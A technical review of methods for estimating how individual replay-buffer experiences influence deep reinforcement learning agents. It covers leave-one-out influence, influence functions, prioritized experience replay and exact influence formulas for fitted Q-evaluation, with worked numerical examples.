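# Estimating the influence of stored experiences on deep reinforcement learning agents

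## Replay buffers and the influence of a single experience

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. In deep RL, neural networks choose the actions. Many deep RL agents keep a record of their past interactions and train on it repeatedly, which raises the question of how an agent would have turned out if one entry had been missing.

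*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) provides an example of the basic terms: training the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, to walk on a real floor without a simulator. The robot's *state* combined the current sensor readings (motor angles, tilt, rotation speed) with the last five readings and actions. An *action* set the swing and extension of each leg. The *reward* rose with forward speed and fell when the robot jerked, pitched too far, or stretched its front legs underneath itself. The *policy*, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each, gave the probability of each action in each state. An *experience*, or transition, is one recorded step, written $(s, a, r, s')$ for state, action, reward and next state. The robot could walk after 160,000 experiences, or about 400 episodes and two hours of training.

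What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a feel for the size of the discount: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The agent cannot know the return in advance, so it learns a *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return expected after action $a$ in state $s$. A good Q-function should agree with itself from one step to the next: the value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of what follows. The *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, is the amount by which it does not:

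$$\delta = r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Suppose the network values a long stride at 10. The robot takes the stride, earns a reward of 1, and lands off balance in a state where the network values its next action at only 5. The target is $1 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.95$, so the TD error is $-4.05$, which means the network had overestimated the stride's value.

### How an actor-critic agent learns

An actor-critic agent keeps separate networks for the policy (the actor) and the Q-function (the critic) and updates them in turn. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, introduced the version on which much later work builds, known as DDPG. Write $\phi$ for the parameters of the Q-function, $\theta$ for those of the policy, $\mathcal{B}$ for the set of stored experiences and $\eta$ for a step size. The critic's update, *policy evaluation*, starts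 by computing a target for each experience,

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a'),$$

where the current policy picks the next action $a'$. It then fits the Q-function to these targets by shrinking the squared TD error, averaged over the stored experiences:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\, \nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}}\left[\left(Q_\phi(s,a) - y\right)^2\right].$$

The actor's update, *policy improvement*, moves the policy towards actions with higher Q-values:

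$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B},\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|s)} \left[Q_\phi(s,a)\right].$$

The bar in $Q_{\bar\phi}$ denotes the target network, a second copy of the Q-function whose weights slowly follow those of the one being trained. Without it, the training target would change abruptly with every update, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning without a target network was very poor in many environments. Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm that trained the Minitaur, has the same two-step structure and adds a bonus for acting randomly.

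We can begin to see from these formulas why the influence of one experience is hard to trace. The stumble after the long stride, for example, enters the critic's update directly and lowers the Q-value of that stride. Because the network shares its parameters across states, the update also shifts the Q-values of similar strides. Those shifted values then serve as targets for the experiences that led up to the stumble, and the policy moves toward actions with higher values under the resulting Q-function. After a few thousand updates, most of the stumble's effect may be on Q-values and actions that have no obvious connection with it.

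### Reusing data and discarding it

The store $\mathcal{B}$ is the *replay buffer*. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, trace the idea to work by Lin in 1992. They describe the usual design as a buffer of fixed size, often a million transitions, in which each new experience overwrites the oldest and from which the agent draws small batches at random. DQN, the agent that made replay standard by learning Atari games, makes one update for every four steps in the environment, so the oldest experience in a full buffer of a million dates from 250,000 updates ago. If each batch holds 32 experiences, each experience is used eight times on average before it is overwritten. Reuse has since grown. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that top-performing agents make four or more updates per step, which is at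 least sixteen times DQN's rate.

Random draws from the buffer let the agent reuse experiences and also break up sequences of similar ones. Consecutive steps of a walking robot look alike, and *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the original DQN paper, argues that shuffling them reduces the variance of the updates. A drawback is that the agent trains on data from policies it no longer follows. This is called *off-policy* learning, and the critic's update above permits it because the stored reward and next state remain valid whichever policy chose the action.

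*On-policy* methods train only on data that the current policy has just produced. The best known is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Each round of PPO collects a new batch of interactions with the current policy and takes several gradient steps on it (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *RL-IF*). The batch is called a rollout buffer, which is confusing because it lasts for only one round. Haarnoja and colleagues attribute much of deep RL's demand for data to this need for new samples.

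PPO nonetheless became the standard for training robots in simulation, where data are easy to generate, and replay has only recently become competitive there. In *FastTD3* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues deployed an off-policy controller on a real full-size humanoid. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), they then trained humanoid walking policies in 15 minutes on one graphics card, much faster than PPO in wall-clock time.

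The overall makeup of the replay buffer affects some agents more than others. When Fedus and colleagues enlarged the buffer from one million to ten million transitions at a fixed ratio of updates to environment steps, the performance of Rainbow, an improved DQN, rose by 28.7%, while that of plain DQN changed by 0.1%. Replacing old data with newer data also usually helped Rainbow. The exceptions were two Atari games with very rare rewards, where agents that drew only on recent policies did not seem to find the reward at all. Treating all old experiences as stale therefore fails in cases where a few of them may be valuable, and finding those few requires a measure that distinguishes individual experiences.

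### Leave-one-out influence

The finer measure is a comparison between two agents, one trained with the experience $e$ and one trained without it. Let $L$ be any number that describes a trained agent. In the notation of Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, the *leave-one-out influence* of $e$ is

$$L\left(Q_{\mathcal{B}\setminus\{e\}},\, \pi_{\mathcal{B}\setminus\{e\}}\right) - L\left(Q_{\mathcal{B}},\, \pi_{\mathcal{B}}\right),$$

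where the subscripts show which data the Q-function and the policy learned from. In short: $L$ without $e$, minus $L$ with everything.

If $L$ is a loss, a positive difference means that the agent got worse without $e$, so $e$ helped, but if $L$ is a return, a positive difference means that $e$ did harm. For example, if the robot's return is 3,000 with all its data and 3,200 without one stumble, the stumble's influence is +200, which means that it lowered the return. Papers also differ in their sign conventions. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which scores the data of on-policy agents, always gives beneficial records a positive score.

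The choice of $L$ matters more than the sign, because it decides what question the number answers. Hiraoka and colleagues use four.

| $L$ | Question about $e$ | Meaning of a positive influence |
|---|---|---|
| Squared TD error | Did $e$ help the Q-function fit its targets? | $e$ helped |
| Q-value of the policy's action | Did $e$ move the policy towards actions with high Q-values? | $e$ did harm |
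| Return | Did $e$ make the robot walk better? | $e$ did harm |
| Bias of the Q-function (relative gap between Q-values and actual returns) | Did $e$ make the Q-function more truthful? | $e$ helped |

An experience can have a good effect by one measure and a bad effect by another. For example, a stumble may make the critic's predictions about falling more accurate but also make the policy so cautious that the robot barely moves. Q-values are an especially indirect guide to performance because the critic that estimates them may be wrong. Lillicrap and colleagues compared Q-values with the returns their agents obtained and found close agreement on simple tasks and worse agreement on hard ones, although the agents still learned good policies on the hard tasks. An experience that greatly affects the accuracy of the Q-function may therefore have little effect on the return.

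The definition also leaves open how to control for randomness in training. Two runs on identical data produce different parameters if their random numbers differ, and that difference can easily exceed the effect of one experience in a million. Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, therefore require both runs to start from the same parameters and use the same batches, apart from the deleted item. For an agent, the experimenter must also decide whether the run without $e$ reuses the original run's later data or collects its own.

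Then there is the bill. To score every experience by retraining, one deletes the first, trains a new agent from scratch, deletes the second instead, trains another, and so on. An agent that adds one experience per iteration has about $I$ experiences after $I$ iterations, and each retraining takes $I$ iterations again, so the total is

$$I \times I = I^2.$$

Hiraoka and colleagues give a typical range for $I$ of $10^3$ to $10^6$. The full procedure takes a million iterations at the bottom of that range, which is manageable, but $10^{12}$ at the top, which would take more than thirty years at a thousand iterations per second. Even the Minitaur's two hours of walking would require about 26 billion iterations, at one iteration per step.

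Deleting experiences in groups takes less computation. With groups of 5,000, a million experiences need 200 retrainings, or $2 \times 10^8$ iterations. But a group's score does not identify which members are responsible for it, and adding up individual scores does not give the group's score. If the buffer holds fifty nearly identical stumbles, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the agent can learn the same thing from the other forty-nine, while removing all fifty might change the gait completely.

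### Influence functions

Supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, has the same problem and an older solution. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) made influence functions, a tool from the robust statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, practical for modern models. The method calculates how the trained model would shift if an example counted very slightly more or less, without deleting the example and retraining.

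Let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Now give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves by some small amount $\Delta$. At the old minimum the gradient of the average loss was zero, and at the new one the gradient of the reweighted loss must be zero, so to first order

$$H\Delta + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

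Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which records how strongly the data as a whole resist a move in each direction. Deleting $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The change in the loss on a test example is then

$$\ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

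A model with a single parameter $\theta$ shows how accurate the approximation is. If the loss on each data point $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, training returns the average of the data, $\hat\theta$. The formula estimates that deleting $z$ changes this average by $(\hat\theta - z)/n$, while the exact change is $(\hat\theta - z)/(n-1)$. For a hundred data points, the two differ by one percent.

For a network with $p$ parameters, building and inverting $H$ would take on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang avoid this by computing only products of $H$ with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They do this calculation once per test example and use the result to score all the training examples.

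The derivation assumes that the parameters minimize a fixed loss, and that this loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (shaped like a single bowl). Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for a logistic regression on handwritten digits, which satisfies these conditions. For a small convolutional network that had not finished converging, and so violated them, the correlation was still 0.86. That is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, the comparison covered the 100 most influential examples, and each retraining run continued from the trained parameters instead of starting from scratch.

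One of their case studies uses such scores to debug a model. They trained a model to predict hospital readmission after removing most of the young children from the data, so that three of the four who remained were readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Its learned weights did not make the cause clear, because 14 other features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence scores for one misjudged child pointed to the four children in the training data, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

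Another use is data cleaning. After flipping a tenth of the labels in a spam dataset, they found the errors faster by inspecting the most influential emails first than by starting with those with the highest loss. Kobayashi and colleagues used their own estimator to delete the most harmful 1% of a set of film reviews, which raised a classifier's accuracy on electronics reviews from 77.0% to 78.3%. Deleting 1% at random gave 76.8%. Researchers can also use influence to explain a prediction by identifying the examples behind it. In RL, they could use it to find the experiences that led to a robot's limp, or to clean a buffer that mixes expert demonstrations with random actions.

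Influence functions cannot be applied unchanged to an agent with a replay buffer because, as Hiraoka and colleagues point out, the loss functions that the method requires are not available. The critic's targets depend on the target network and the policy, which both keep changing. The actor has no labels, only a Q-function that is still being trained, and the buffer grows as learning goes on. There is therefore no single fixed loss for $\hat\theta$ to minimize. The 0.86 correlation is weak evidence that the formula would work here, because the unconverged network in that test had a fixed loss to converge to. One could freeze the target network, the policy and the buffer, then apply the formula to the critic's update as an ordinary regression. The result would describe how $e$ affects that one regression, but would miss the effects $e$ had already had on the targets. Hiraoka and colleagues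 instead use masks that keep part of the network from training on $e$.

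## Prioritized replay: ranking experiences by prediction error

Retraining an agent without each experience in turn takes far too much computation for a large buffer, but the agent already computes a TD error for every experience it replays. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan et al., 2015) uses the size of this error to decide which experiences to replay more often. Ideally, the agent would replay the experiences it can learn most from. How much it can learn from each one is not directly available, so the size of the TD error serves as a proxy, since a large error means that the Q-function predicted the outcome badly.

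"Prioritized Experience Replay" uses a toy task to show why the choice of experiences can matter so much. An agent walks along a row of $n$ states with two actions in each. The wrong action ends the episode, the correct one moves the agent forward, and the agent receives a reward only at the end of the row. With 16 states, a buffer that covers every possible sequence of actions holds 131,070 experiences, and only one of them contains the reward. Uniform replay therefore uses nearly all its updates on experiences without a reward. Always replaying the experience with the largest prediction error reduced the number of updates needed to learn the task by orders of magnitude.

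This greedy rule has drawbacks in larger tasks. The agent refreshes an error only when it replays the experience, so one low early score can bury an experience for good, while a small set of high-error experiences takes up most of the training. Schaul and colleagues therefore draw experience $i$ at random with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon,$$

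where the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps experiences with zero error in play and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the errors count. At $\alpha = 0$ the sampling is uniform. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a stumble with a TD error of $-4.05$ comes up about 14 times as often as a step with an error of 0.05, although its error is 81 times as large. A second version sets $p_i$ to one divided by the experience's rank, which makes it insensitive to outliers.

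Uneven sampling also changes the values that the Q-function converges to. To correct for this, the agent multiplies each update by a weight

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N \cdot P(i)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of experiences in the buffer. At $\beta = 1$ the product $P(i)\,w_i$ equals $1/N$ for every experience, so the average update is the same as under uniform replay: the agent sees the stumble more often but takes a smaller step each time. Schaul and colleagues raise $\beta$ gradually and reach 1 only at the end of training. They also divide the weights by the largest one in the batch to prevent very large steps.

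*Prioritized Experience Replay* tested the method on Atari games, using the same network, buffer size and batch size as the DQN agents it was compared with. Apart from the sampling, only the step size changed. It was cut to a quarter because high-error experiences produce larger gradients. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, rank-based priorities raised DQN's median score over 49 games from 48% to 106%, with improvements in 41 games. For Double DQN, a variant that overestimates Q-values less, the median over 57 games rose from 111% to 128% with proportional priorities, but only to 113% with rank-based ones. Each game had only one training run, so differences on individual games are unreliable. The method still became a standard component of later agents. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, notes that it was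 one of the most influential parts of Rainbow.

### What one update does to other Q-values

Schaul and colleagues suggested that the number of times an agent replays an experience roughly indicates how useful it was. Priority takes little compute, but it is an incomplete estimate of influence, as working through a single update shows.

Suppose the agent replays $e = (s,a,r,s')$, whose TD error is $\delta_e$. Holding the target fixed and absorbing a factor of 2 into the step size $\eta$, the critic's parameters change by

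$$\Delta\phi = \eta\,\delta_e\,\nabla_\phi Q_\phi(s,a).$$

Now take any other state $x$ and action $b$. To first order, its Q-value changes by its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

$$\Delta Q(x,b) \approx \nabla_\phi Q_\phi(x,b)^\top \Delta\phi = \eta\,\delta_e\,\nabla_\phi Q_\phi(x,b)^\top \nabla_\phi Q_\phi(s,a).$$

The inner product of the two gradients measures how much the network's predictions for $(x,b)$ and $(s,a)$ depend on the same parameters. If the Q-function is a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, the inner product is zero for any two different pairs, so an update changes only the entry it targets. If we add one constant feature that all entries share, much as Schaul and colleagues do in a version of their toy task, each update moves every other Q-value half as far as the one it targets. In a neural network, the inner product can be large,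 small or negative. The influence-function formula has a similar structure, with the inverse Hessian between the two gradients.

Priority depends on $|\delta_e|$ but not on the inner product. If $\eta = 0.01$, an experience with a TD error of 4 and an inner product of 0.5 changes the Q-value of a particular stride by 0.02. Another, with an error of 1 and an inner product of 10, changes it by 0.10. The first experience gets the higher priority, although the second has five times the effect. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign of the TD error, so we cannot tell from the priority whether the Q-value went up or down.

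Priority also reflects only the latest TD error, whereas leave-one-out influence covers all of an experience's effects during training, including indirect effects on later targets and on the policy. In the toy task, once the Q-function has learned the value of the single rewarded experience, that experience's TD error and priority are close to zero. Yet an agent trained without it would never see a reward and would learn that every action has zero value.

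### Gain and need

A better account of what a replay is worth comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to explain which memories a resting rat's brain replays. As *Exploring replay* explains, what matters about an update is whether it changes the agent's behaviour. The value of replaying an experience is then a product:

$$\text{value} = \underbrace{\sum_b \left[\pi_{\text{new}}(b|s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(b|s)\right] Q_{\text{new}}(s,b)}_{\text{gain}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\sum_{i \ge 0} \gamma^i \Pr(S_{t+i} = s)}_{\text{need}}.$$

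The *gain* is how much better the agent does in state $s$ because the update changed its choice there. The *need* is the expected number of visits to $s$, with later visits discounted.

Suppose an agent always picks the action with the highest Q-value, and it values a long stride at 10 and a short one at 8. Replaying the stumble with a step size of 1 lowers the long stride's value to 5.95, so the agent switches to the short stride, for a gain of $8 - 5.95 = 2.05$. The replay is worth $3 \times 2.05 = 6.15$ if the need is 3, and nothing if the agent will never be in that state again. If the long stride had instead gone unexpectedly well, with a TD error of $+4.05$, the experience would have the same priority, but the gain would be zero because the agent already preferred the long stride.

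Li, Lu and Miao (2021), in *Revisiting Prioritized Experience Replay*, connected this kind of value to the TD error. They left out need and measured how far a replay moves the highest Q-value in the state. For a table,

$$\left|\max_b Q_{\text{new}}(s,b) - \max_b Q_{\text{old}}(s,b)\right| \le \eta\,|\delta_e|,$$

because the update moves a single entry by $\eta\delta_e$ and the maximum cannot move further than that. They proved the same bound for the gain. A small TD error therefore guarantees that a replay has little value of this kind, but a large one guarantees nothing. In their simulated maze, many experiences with sizeable errors had a value of exactly zero, mostly because they recorded actions that the agent would not have chosen anyway.

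Another of their examples, a row of $N$ squares with four possible moves and cheese at the eastern end, shows the effect of this looseness. Uniform replay needs $4N^2$ replays on average to learn the way to the cheese, replay by TD error needs $4N$, and replay by true value needs $N$. For ten squares that is 400, 40 and 10. Replay by TD error achieves most of the possible reduction, but it still wastes replays on moves north and south that lead nowhere.

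I would not lean on the bound for deep agents.

Li and colleagues extended the bound to neural networks by replacing the Q-value after the update with the update's target. The extended bound therefore does not describe how the gradient step changes the network, including its effects on other states.

### A random reward and a hundred duplicates

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, use a simple gamble to show that TD error can stay high when there is nothing left to learn. A safe action always pays 2. A risky action pays 100 with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 risky attempts, including 100 jackpots, and the Q-function has correctly learned the value 1. Every jackpot still has a TD error of 99, and replaying it more cannot remove that error. Deleting one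 jackpot would lower the average only from 1 to about 0.99, and the agent would still choose the safe action.

Replaying the jackpots more often does harm. At $\alpha = 0.6$, they make up 1% of the risky attempts but about 14% of the risky attempts drawn for replay. Without weights to correct for this, the risky action's Q-value rises to about 5.4, where the upward and downward updates balance, and the agent prefers the wrong action. The experiments fit this calculation. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.4, prioritized replay earned 0.95 less per attempt, averaged over training, than a variant that uses priorities to choose the action but draws its outcomes at their true frequencies. The largest possible gap is about 1. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the gap nearly disappeared.

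Duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose a buffer of 10,000 experiences contains 100 identical copies of the stumble, each with a TD error of $-4.05$, and that the other errors are all 0.05. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the copies account for about 12% of all draws, and each has the highest priority in the buffer. If the agent stores its Q-values in a table, uses a step size of 0.1 and replays the stumble 20 times under uniform sampling, the magnitude of the error shrinks to $4.05 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 0.49$. Without one copy, the agent would replay the stumble 19.8 times on average, and the magnitude would shrink to about 0.50. Removing one copy therefore changes the Q-value by about 0.01, and a hundred such effects add up to only about 1, whereas removing all the copies would change it by 3.56.

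### When prioritization helps deep agents

Recent studies have found much smaller and less consistent benefits than the original Atari experiments did. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) tested prioritization on a chain of 50 states with a reward at the far end, where it should excel. Prioritization sped up learning when the agent only had to predict the value of a fixed policy and stored its estimates in a table. When the agent also had to choose its actions, no prioritized variant consistently beat uniform replay, either on the chain or on four standard control tasks with 100 runs per method.

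With neural networks, the simplest variant even made predictions worse early in training. The likely cause is the inner product that priority ignores, through which repeatedly replaying the rewarded step also raises the values of nearby states. This creates new errors there, which lead to still more replays. Updating the target network less often reduced the problem. Panahi and colleagues also tried priorities based on a learned estimate of the *expected* TD error, which averages out random rewards. This worked well for predictions stored in a table and in a noisy prediction task where the simplest variant failed. With networks it generally did worse than uniform replay, so noise alone cannot explain the disappointing results. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) instead addresses the noise problem by basing priorities on estimates of uncertainty.

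Noisy rewards can still make prioritized replay much worse than uniform replay. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof trained agents on five small Atari-like games in which they occasionally subtracted 30 from a reward and raised the other rewards slightly to keep the average unchanged. In Freeway, the average return over training was 1.8 with prioritized replay and 49.1 with uniform replay. Prioritized replay also did far worse in three other games and slightly better in Breakout. Drawing outcomes at their stored frequencies recovered most of the loss. The test is harsh because these agents trained on squared errors, whereas Schaul and colleagues clipped rewards and TD errors to between $-1$ and 1, which removes most outliers.

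The benefit of non-uniform replay also depends on how often the agent reuses its data. In *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) compared sampling methods on simulated humanoids. On 29 tasks with FastTD3, which collects data much faster than it trains on them, priorities based on TD error did about as well as uniform replay. When one agent learned 20 tasks at once, these priorities brought modest gains but required substantially more computation. A simpler rule that favours recent experiences did better in both settings and learned up to 1.35 times as fast as uniform replay with FastTD3. Its advantage shrank as the number of replays per environment step grew, to 1.2% for an agent that reused its data heavily. Schaul and colleagues had noticed that newer experiences tend to have larger TD errors, so some of the benefit of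 prioritization may come from favouring new data.

### How much of the buffer an agent needs

Korniak and colleagues found that uniform replay from the latest 300,000 experiences beat uniform replay from the latest million, whereas Fedus and colleagues had found that Rainbow improved with a larger buffer. Old experiences were still useful, since the best rule kept the full million and made the newest about a thousand times as likely to be sampled as the oldest. A method with the same average recency as this rule, but with its draws concentrated more narrowly on new data, did worse than uniform replay from the full buffer.

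In *Endpoint Replay*, Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) compressed the old data instead. On Atari, their agent keeps the latest 10,000 experiences intact and condenses older ones into jumps of ten steps. Each jump records the first state and action, the discounted sum of the ten rewards, and the state and action at which the next jump begins. On average across 12 games, this agent did slightly better with a tenth of the usual storage than an agent with a million experiences, and slightly worse with a fiftieth.

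Keeping a sample of isolated experiences worked much worse. The target for an experience depends on the Q-value of the next state and action, and no update corrects that value directly if the buffer no longer holds an experience that starts there. In a test on a simulated pinball task, the researchers used each method to cut 1,000 experiences to about 100. The values at the ends of the jumps converged to the correct returns, while the values that the isolated experiences relied on diverged.

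This result shows that the effect of deleting an experience depends on what else is in the buffer. In a full buffer, similar experiences may correct the same Q-value and make the deletion harmless, but in a thinned buffer the deletion can leave the preceding experience with a target that no remaining experience corrects. The result does not imply that nine experiences in ten have no influence, because the jumps retain the rewards of the steps they skip.

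## Exact influence of a transition on an estimated policy value

Deleting an experience has a much simpler effect when the policy is fixed and no new data arrive. This is the case in *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data collected by one policy to estimate how well another would perform. For example, a hospital might use records of how its doctors treated patients to estimate the results of a different treatment rule before anyone tries it. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) derived formulas for how removing one transition from the data changes such an estimate. They wanted to find the few records that affect an estimate most, so that doctors could check them.

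### Fitted Q-evaluation

Gottesman and colleagues assume that the policy under evaluation, $\pi$, always picks the same action, $\pi(s)$, in a given state $s$. Its value $v$ is the average return it would earn from the start of an episode.

*Fitted Q-evaluation* estimates this value through a series of regressions. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it to check whether policies learned from old data would respect constraints, such as keeping a simulated racing car in its lane. The procedure starts from an arbitrary Q-function, $Q_0$. In round $k$ it computes a target for each stored transition $i$,

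$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}(s'_i, \pi(s'_i)),$$

and then fits $Q_k$ to these targets by least squares. If all goes well, the Q-function stops changing after enough rounds. Averaging $Q(s,\pi(s))$ over the start states then gives the estimate $\hat v$. This is the critic's update from an actor-critic agent, with the policy held fixed and each regression run to completion.

A dataset of four transitions illustrates the calculation. Every episode starts in state A and moves at random to B or C, and the recorded action is always the one $\pi$ would choose.

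| Transition | From | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | A | B | 0 |
| $e_2$ | A | C | 0 |
| $e_3$ | B | end | 10 |
| $e_4$ | C | end | 0 |

Let $\gamma = 0.9$, let $Q_0$ be zero everywhere, and let the fit give each state the average of its targets. The first round sets B to 10 and leaves A and C at 0. In the second round, $e_1$ has a target of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and $e_2$ a target of 0, so A rises to 4.5. A third round changes nothing, and $\hat v = 4.5$.

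### Total, individual and normalized influence

The *total influence* of transition $j$ is the leave-one-out influence with the estimated value as the measure:

$$I_j = \hat v_{-j} - \hat v,$$

where the subscript $-j$ means that the calculation leaves out transition $j$. A negative number means that the transition was raising the estimate. The *individual influence* is the same difference at a single stored state-action pair $i$:

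$$I_{i,j} = Q_{-j}(s_i,a_i) - Q(s_i,a_i).$$

The total influence of transition $j$, written $I_j$, is the average of $I_{i,j}$ over the transitions $i$ that start an episode with the action $\pi$ would choose. Gottesman and colleagues use the *normalized influence*, $|I_j|/|\hat v|$, to decide which transitions to examine further. Expressed as a percentage, this ratio is easy to explain to a doctor, but it is hard to interpret when the estimated value $\hat v$ is close to zero.

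### Removing one neighbour

States described by real numbers, such as blood pressures, rarely repeat exactly. The first method therefore estimates $Q(s,a)$ as the average target of its neighbours, which are all stored transitions that start within some distance of $(s,a)$. With discrete actions, neighbours must also have the same action.

Suppose a pair has $n$ neighbours whose targets average $q$. The targets add up to $nq$, so without transition $j$ the average becomes $(nq - y_j)/(n-1)$, and the change is

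$$\frac{nq - y_j}{n-1} - q = \frac{q - y_j}{n-1}.$$

If the pair is the one where $j$ starts, $y_j - q$ is the TD error of $j$. The immediate effect of removing a transition is therefore its negative TD error divided by the number of remaining neighbours. Prioritized replay uses the size of the TD error without this division.

The change then spreads to earlier states, because their targets contain the value that has just moved. To track this, write $q_i$ for the estimate at $(s_i,a_i)$ and $q'_i$ for the estimate at the pair that follows it, $(s'_i,\pi(s'_i))$. Let $n_i$ and $n'_i$ be the numbers of neighbours of these two pairs. The matrix $M$ has the entry $1/n_i$ in row $i$ and column $k$ if transition $k$ is a neighbour of the first pair, and 0 otherwise. $M'$ does the same for the second pair with $1/n'_i$. Multiplying by either matrix takes an average over neighbours, so

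$$q = M(r + \gamma q'), \qquad q' = M'(r + \gamma q').$$

Substituting the second equation into itself again and again, and then into the first, gives

$$q = M\left(I + \gamma M' + \gamma^2 M'^2 + \dots\right) r = \Phi r.$$

The entry $\Phi_{ik}$ is the weight of transition $k$'s reward in the estimate at $i$. It includes every chain of neighbour links between the two, with a discount for each link. In the toy dataset, the weights for state A are 0.5 for $e_1$ and $e_2$ and 0.45 for $e_3$ and $e_4$. Only $e_3$ has a nonzero reward, so the estimated value of A is $0.45 \times 10 = 4.5$.

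Now remove $j$. For each transition $k$ that leads into the neighbourhood of $j$, the value $q'_k$ changes by $(q'_k - y_j)/(n'_k - 1)$, and the target of $k$ changes by $\gamma$ times that. A change in the target of $k$ has the same effect as an equal change in its reward, and $\Phi_{ik}$ already gives the effect of a reward. Adding the direct effect, if $j$ is a neighbour of $i$, to these indirect ones yields the individual influence:

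$$I_{i,j} = \underbrace{\frac{q_i - y_j}{n_i - 1}}_{\text{if } j \text{ is a neighbour of } i} + \sum_{k \text{ leading to } j} \gamma\, \Phi_{ik}\, \frac{q'_k - y_j}{n'_k - 1}.$$

The last fraction divides by zero if $j$ is the only neighbour of the pair that follows $k$. In that case the definition settles the matter. Before the removal, $q'_k$ is an average of one target, so it equals $y_j$. Afterwards there are no data, and the method sets the value to zero. The change is $-y_j$, so the term in the sum becomes

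$$-\gamma\, \Phi_{ik}\, y_j.$$

Gottesman and colleagues omit the minus sign from this term, apparently by mistake, since in their explanation the value falls to zero.

Setting a state's value to zero when the only evidence about it is deleted can make that state look as good as possible. This happens when all rewards are zero or negative, as in the paper's hospital data, because zero is then the highest value a state can have.

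### Influence in the toy dataset

Removing $e_1$ changes the value of A by $(4.5 - 9)/(2-1) = -4.5$, and removing $e_2$ changes it by $+4.5$. Each transition has a normalized influence of 100%, as expected for an estimate based on two episodes. Removing $e_3$ leaves B without data, so the change at A is $-0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10 = -4.5$. Removing $e_4$ changes nothing, because the value of C was already zero.

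Next, suppose that ten transitions leave A, five for B and five for C. The estimate is still 4.5, but each of the ten has an influence of only $4.5/9 = 0.5$, positive or negative. The influence of $e_3$ depends on the other four episodes that reached B. If they took an action that $\pi$ would not take, $e_3$ is still the only usable evidence about B, and its influence is as large as before. If they took the action that $\pi$ would take and also earned 10, its influence falls to zero.

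| Transition removed | Two leave A, one leaves B | Ten leave A, one leaves B | Ten leave A, five leave B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −4.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A to C | +4.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| B to the reward of 10 | −4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| C to the end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TD errors are a poor guide to influence here, as in the toy task of Schaul and colleagues. The TD error of $e_3$ is zero in all three columns. The transitions that leave A have a TD error of magnitude 4.5 in every column, while their influence falls by a factor of nine.

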